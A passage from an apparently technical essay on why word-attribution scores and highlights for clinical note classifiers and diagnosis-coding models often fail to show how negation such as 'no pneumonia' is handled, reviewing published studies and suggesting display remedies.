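None of these studies traced negation in a classifier of clinical notes. Zhou and colleagues used short prompts with an explicit negation and compared one correct word with one wrong word. Their best examples of construction also have natural alternatives, such as "solid" for "not gas". "No pneumonia" has no such alternative, so a clinical model might rely more on suppression or use some other method.

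Internal analysis doesn't escape the problems of additive scores either. The vector that determines the answer is a sum of the outputs of all the layers:

$$h_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{i=1}^{L} (a_i + m_i)$$

Here *e* is the initial vector for the last token, and *a<sub>i</sub>* and *m<sub>i</sub>* are the attention and MLP outputs of layer *i*. To find important MLP layers, Zhou and colleagues scored each one by how much it directly adds to one answer's lead over the other. An early head that carries information from "not" to "amphibian" could score close to zero on this measure, even if the correct answer depends on it, because it acts only through later layers. Finding such a head requires ablation or a similar experiment.

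A word score can show how a model's output depends on a word. Internal analysis can show whether the model combined "no" with a finding and whether something later overrode the result, but it requires the model's weights and a lot of work for each kind of sentence. Researchers can also use the two together, first identifying words that the model combines with an interaction method such as SPEX, then looking for where in the model the combination happens.

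A good clinical test would use the note "No effusion. Pneumonia in the left lower lobe." Researchers could subtract a negation direction from the model's vectors at "effusion" only, then at "pneumonia" only. If the model correctly applies the negation only to effusion, the first change should raise the model's score for effusion and the second should have little effect on its score for pneumonia.

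## Word scores in clinical practice and in the eyes of readers

Clinical researchers usually present word scores as a ranked list of the words that mattered most to a model or as highlights on the note. Negation is a problem for both, but a reader can often tell from a highlighted note that a word was negated, and almost never from a list.

### Lists that leave out "no"

Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained a transformer on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a patient's hospital stay was longer than the group's median. They then ran three demonstrations with LIME.

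For 20 patients, Miok and colleagues took the ten words with the highest LIME scores and removed them one at a time, starting with the highest. The model's confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two words and changed little after the third or fourth. They conclude that most of the listed words hardly matter. That may be right, but interactions between words can produce the same pattern. Once the software has removed "fever" from "no fever", removing "no" may change nothing, even though removing "no" from the full note would change the model's confidence.

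For the second demonstration, Miok and colleagues pooled the top ten words from 20 summaries and charted the most frequent ones. The chart included underscores, numbers and the words "no", "and" and "Your", which they call non-informative. They drew a second chart without symbols and stopwords (very common words that text software often ignores). The remaining words, such as "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy", look much more medical.

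"No" is one of the most common negation cues in clinical notes. LIME normally removes every "no" at once, so its score for the word measures how the model's prediction changes when all the denied symptoms in a summary read as present. We expect a large score for a model that handles negation well. The score could also be noise, as Miok and colleagues assume, but they didn't test this.

The cleaned-up chart is also harder to interpret than it looks, because "pain" could come from notes in which the patient has pain, had it before an operation or denies it. Miok and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can discard expressions that make sense only in context, and they suggest identifying medical phrases before removing stopwords. This would help with negation only if the software kept the negation cue in the phrase.

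For the third demonstration, they wrote a note about a 65-year-old woman with chest pain, and LIME made 500 copies with random words masked. The model gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 75% for a long stay, although some were close to nonsense, such as one in which "Vitals stable" had become "Vitals". This supports the earlier worry about explanations based on broken text. However, the model had learned from kidney-stone patients, so even the complete note was unlike its training data. Without the model's output for the complete note, we also can't tell how much the masking changed the prediction.

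In *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a model to predict deaths in hospital among intensive care patients with heart failure. They calculated Integrated Gradients scores for the patients' admission notes and also filtered the results, removing numbers, separators and tokens of one or two characters, which excludes "no". The top 20 meaningful tokens included "failure", "pain", "pneumonia" and "fall". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that negation can completely change the meaning of a word like "fall", and they plan to use NegEx in future work.

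Their discussion also shows how easily people supply the missing context. They link "status", "reflex" and "shock" to patients' mental state, but in intensive care "shock" usually means dangerously poor blood flow, and "status" is often part of "status post", which introduces a past operation.

Adding up scores over many patients causes another problem, even without a filter. Suppose 100 notes mention pneumonia and 75 of them negate it, which is about the share in the Pittsburgh reports. To keep the sums simple, assume each note contains only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The table shows the total Shapley value of "pneumonia" for three classifiers.

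| Classifier | From 25 patients with pneumonia | From 75 patients without it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores "no" | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| "No" cancels the finding | 25 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| "No" reverses the output | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The classifier that ignores negation ranks "pneumonia" first. For the classifier that handles negation perfectly, 60% of the word's total score still comes from patients who don't have the disease. A ranked list of words would not show that the first classifier ignores negation, or how much of the second one's score comes from patients without pneumonia.

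### Highlights as evidence for a diagnosis code

Highlights on the original text have a clearer use in medical coding. A coder may have to read thousands of words and choose from more than 140,000 diagnosis and procedure codes. Software can suggest the codes, but she still has to find the text that justifies each one.

Most research systems for this task have highlighted the words with the highest attention weights. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) gave an early reason to doubt this practice in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*. They trained LSTMs to predict outcomes such as death within a year and readmission to hospital. Adding attention made the predictions much better, but the attention weights agreed only modestly with gradient scores, with an average rank correlation between 0.24 and 0.49 depending on the task. Shuffling the weights, or replacing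 them with very different ones, usually gave the same prediction, so the highlights could have been on entirely different words.

In their test of predicting death within a year, the LSTM with attention had an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression on a bag of words scored 0.82, even though it ignores word order and so can't tell which finding a "no" belongs to. Good predictions on this kind of task are therefore not evidence that a model handles negation.

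To test highlights properly, researchers need to know which text a coder would point to. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023), in *MDACE*, hired professional coders to mark this text in hospital records. For 302 inpatient charts, the coders marked 3,934 pieces of text, enough to justify each code. For 52 charts coded for doctors' fees, they marked all the evidence they found. The marked pieces average about two tokens. *Code Like Humans* (2025) describes MDACE as still one of very few public resources of this kind.

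Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, used MDACE to compare attribution methods. They also introduced their own, AttInGrad, which multiplies a token's attention weight by the size of its gradient score:

$$\phi_{ij} = A_{ji}\,\Bigl\| x_i \odot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} \Bigr\|_2$$

Here *A<sub>ji</sub>* is the attention from code *j* to token *i*, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the token's embedding and *f<sub>j</sub>* is the model's output for the code. Attention and gradients were often wrong about different tokens, so multiplying them favours tokens that rank highly on both.

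The table shows how well the highlights matched the coders' marks. "Top five" is the share of marked tokens that were among the five highest-scoring tokens.

| Method and training | F1 | No highlight at all | Top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention, ordinary training | 36.6 | 21.1% | 40.3% |
| Integrated Gradients, ordinary training | 31.9 | 5.2% | 37.1% |
| AttInGrad, ordinary training | 41.5 | 3.0% | 44.9% |
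| AttInGrad, trained to ignore unneeded words | 41.9 | 2.8% | 45.5% |
| Attention, trained on the coders' marks | 42.2 | 13.5% | 45.3% |

AttInGrad nearly matched the method trained on marked evidence, which is expensive to produce. It also outperformed attention in deletion tests of faithfulness, though those tests have the weaknesses described earlier.

AttInGrad scores can never be negative, because both factors in the formula are zero or positive. This is a limitation for negation that the table can't show. If "no" lowers the output for a code, AttInGrad either leaves the word unmarked or highlights it as though it supported the code.

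Edin and colleagues also found that attention often highlighted punctuation. Tokens without letters or digits made up 32.2% of the test documents but only 5.8% of the coders' evidence. Setting the scores of these tokens to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5 to 40.2. The researchers suspect that the network stores information about surrounding words at these positions. If so, zeroing the scores makes the highlights look better but hides part of how the model works, much as a stopword filter hides "no".

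### Why these tests miss negated findings

In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) argue that it is often enough for a highlight to direct the coder to the right passage. They therefore count "proximate" matches as well as exact ones. In a proximate match, every piece of marked evidence shares a token with the highlights, and any extra highlighted tokens are close by. The best model highlighted at least one correct token in about 80% of the 586 test cases. In roughly half of the cases with no overlap, it had highlighted equivalent words elsewhere in the document.

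Neither evaluation tests how the highlights treat denied findings. In MDACE, coders marked evidence only for the codes they confirmed. A patient with "no evidence of pneumonia" normally gets no pneumonia code, so nobody marks the phrase.

If a model wrongly assigns the code anyway, there is nothing to compare its highlight with. Beckh and colleagues say that such false positives cannot readily be evaluated and recommend at least reporting how many there are. They do evaluate explanations for the codes the model missed, which were 212 of the 586 cases. In everyday use, however, a coder sees the wrong suggestions but not the missing ones.

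*Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) illustrates the error with a constructed example in which a model assigns a code for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) to the sentence "No evidence of pulmonary embolism on CT scan." MDACE's documents contain negations that could cause similar errors. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) prints one MDACE test case in which a patient with arm pain "denies any numbness" in her hand.

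Highlights for correct codes can hide the same problem. Suppose a summary says "No pneumonia on admission" and later describes a pneumonia that the patient caught in hospital. A model that highlights both mentions loses points for the first, but it would lose the same points for highlighting a second genuine mention that the coder had skipped to save time. The scores therefore can't distinguish denied findings from harmless duplicates. Beckh and colleagues found many such duplicates, including one case where the model highlighted "hypertension" in four places.

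References to the past are handled slightly better, because some codes describe a patient's history. For a code meaning former nicotine dependence, one coder marked only the time cue, "in the distant past", in a sentence about smoking, and left out the finding. Beckh and colleagues point out that these words alone don't justify the code and that a link to the smoking is missing.

### When a highlight is enough

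A highlight can help a coder without showing how the model processed negation, because the coder can read the rest of the sentence. Suppose the software suggests a code for pulmonary embolism and highlights those two words in "No evidence of pulmonary embolism on CT scan." The coder sees the "No" and rejects the code.

The best case for word scores in clinical work is a coder who uses them to find a passage and then judges it herself. She doesn't need to know whether the model combined the words or only counted them, as long as she checks every suggestion.

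Highlighting works best when the text is short and the whole sentence is visible, as in a three-line radiology report. In a long discharge summary, the coder may skip text that isn't highlighted. If the software highlights "pneumonia" in the admission note, she may never reach the sentence near the end that says "pneumonia was ruled out". The software is meant to highlight evidence for the code, and that sentence is evidence against it. Even if an unsigned method like AttInGrad highlighted the sentence, it couldn't show that the sentence counts against the code.

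The argument fails for ranked lists, because someone who sees "pneumonia" on a list of words from thousands of patients has no sentence to read. It also fails for an engineer who wants to know whether the model will make the same mistake again, because reading the sentence tells her only about the patient.

### How people read the colours

Even when the scores are right, people may not read the colours as intended. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews, with each word in a random shade. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to a model. Since the shades were random, any influence on the ratings other than shade had to come from the words or the display.

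Shade affected ratings most by far, but word length also mattered. Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. "No" has two letters and "pneumonia" has nine, so at the same shade readers would probably rate "no" as less important. Schuff and colleagues suspect that length matters because a longer word has a larger coloured area. The effect also appeared in German and with real Integrated Gradients scores, and it disappeared when they replaced the colours with bar charts.

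Workers also gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative sentiment. Schuff and colleagues think people partly answered an easier question, how important the word would be to them. For a doctor reading "No evidence of pneumonia", this bias could counteract the effect of word length. She knows "no" is crucial, so she may assume the model used it, whatever its shade.

Some workers also misunderstood very light shades, treating them as no colour at all. One commented that the model "probably didn't even notice" a lightly shaded name. In the earlier calculations, "possible" in "possible pneumonia" scored only −0.2 with a classifier that handled the hedge well. Readers who saw that score as a light shade on a heat map could easily conclude that the classifier had missed the hedge.

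How important a word seems to readers also depends on the words next to it. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar study with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. It compared words that form a common phrase, such as "New York", with words that are merely adjacent. With random shades, a strongly coloured word made the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, while a strongly coloured but unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important by contrast. With real SHAP scores, the influence within phrases came from the word on the right instead, and its direction depended on the word's own shade.

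It's therefore hard to predict how a dark "no" would change people's impression of "evidence" or "pneumonia". The readers were also laypeople reading everyday text. They judged only how important a word was, so the studies didn't test whether they could tell which word "no" applied to.

### What clinicians prefer

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, to compare four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts deaths in hospital: LIME highlights, attention highlights, similar past patients and short written reasons from GPT-4. Fifteen preferred the written reasons, 12 preferred LIME, and none preferred attention highlights.

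Speed was one argument for highlights. Of those who preferred LIME, 75% said it saved considerable or significant time, compared with 67% of those who preferred written reasons. One participant said that highlighting "saves time and we need that", but that written reasons would be better with more time to read.

The main complaint about the attention highlights, made by 21 participants, was that many of the highlighted words were irrelevant. Several objected to highlights on words like "of" and "with". Such complaints give designers a reason to filter out short function words, but a standard stopword list is likely to remove "no" as well. A safer filter would keep known negation cues.

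The popularity of the written reasons is weak evidence that they are faithful to the classifier. GPT-4 received the note and the predicted outcome and had to give reasons for and against that outcome, without any information about how the classifier had reached its prediction. GPT-4 can correctly write that a patient has no chest pain, while the classifier may have counted "chest pain" as a sign of danger.

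Giving a language model access to the classifier doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026) let GPT-4o test a classifier that judged whether medical research articles used rigorous methods. GPT-4o chose which words to mask, saw how the classifier's output changed, and then scored each token.

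The researchers masked tokens in order of their scores and measured the average change in the classifier's probability. A good ranking should produce a large change.

| Explainer | Average change in probability |
| --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.225 |
| SHAP | 0.222 |
| GPT-4o, shown the words | 0.029 |
| GPT-4o, shown only their positions | 0.025 |

GPT-4o did far worse, although it tried more combinations than SHAP needed, and it cost about a dollar per article. It dates from 2024, so current models may do better. Even SHAP and Integrated Gradients had a correlation of only 0.37, so a reader's impression of a classifier could depend heavily on which one the software used. The study used research articles rather than patient notes and didn't test negation separately.

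### Practical remedies

The easiest improvement is to show the full clause around each highlight. Instead of "pulmonary embolism" alone, the coder would see "No evidence of pulmonary embolism on CT scan." Jacovi and colleagues question whether word-level displays should continue, and Hong and Roth's finding that sentences helped predict a model's answers far more than single words supports that doubt. The coding system by Douglas and colleagues already expands highlights to the whole medical term, but it should also include the negation cue. If the clause is under a heading such as "Family History", the software should show the heading too.

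Showing readers a full clause helps them understand the note, but they learn nothing new about the model from it. Showing full clauses also doesn't work for a ranked list, because there are too many to show.

For lists, software can attach an assertion status to each finding, which would split "pneumonia" into two entries, one for patients who have it and one for patients who don't. *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025) uses a suitable scheme for labelling such text by hand. In "She slipped but did not fall", annotators highlight only the words for the event, label them as a fall and add a negation attribute. Separate entries for falls that happened and falls that didn't would address the problem that Gao and colleagues noticed with "fall".

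Tests of assertion detection showed that software can assign these labels fairly well, though it is weaker on doubt. The display needs separate fields for presence, certainty, time and person. The prompt that Kocaman and colleagues gave GPT-4o instead asked for a single status, even when several applied.

In *ShifaMind*, Sved and Lu (2026) accounted for negation when training a coding model. The model shows users a score for each of 160 concepts, such as fever or diabetes. The training labels for these scores come from rules based on NegEx, which mark a concept as present only if the note mentions it without negating it.

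However, a separate part of the network chooses the codes without using the displayed scores, so a low score for "fever" doesn't prove that the codes reflect the absence of fever. Sved and Lu tested a stricter design that predicts codes only from the displayed scores. Its average F1 across codes was 16.4, compared with 71.2 for their own model. Status labels from a separate program likewise describe only the note, and the display should make that clear.

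Testing the model on edited text does provide evidence about the classifier. If the software suggests a code for pulmonary embolism, it can delete the "No" and run the model again on "Evidence of pulmonary embolism on CT scan." The output should rise sharply. If it barely changes, the model probably ignored the "No", provided that the output wasn't already near its maximum and the rest of the note doesn't show whether the patient has an embolism. Swapping two findings, as in the earlier minimal pairs, tests scope in the same way. The edited sentences should read naturally, since Miok and colleagues' model could give confident predictions for fragments.

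Interaction scores for known negation cues are the most informative addition to a heat map, but also the hardest to read. A program like NegEx can supply likely pairs of cue and finding, and software could draw a line between the two, such as from "No" to "pulmonary embolism", instead of printing another number. Scope would still need testing with the swapped sentence.

A hospital could show full clauses and label findings automatically in every note, and test the edited versions only when the model suggests a code for a finding labelled absent, historical or someone else's. Those are the cases where the label or the code is most likely to be wrong, and an auditor can start by reading the sentence that contains the finding.
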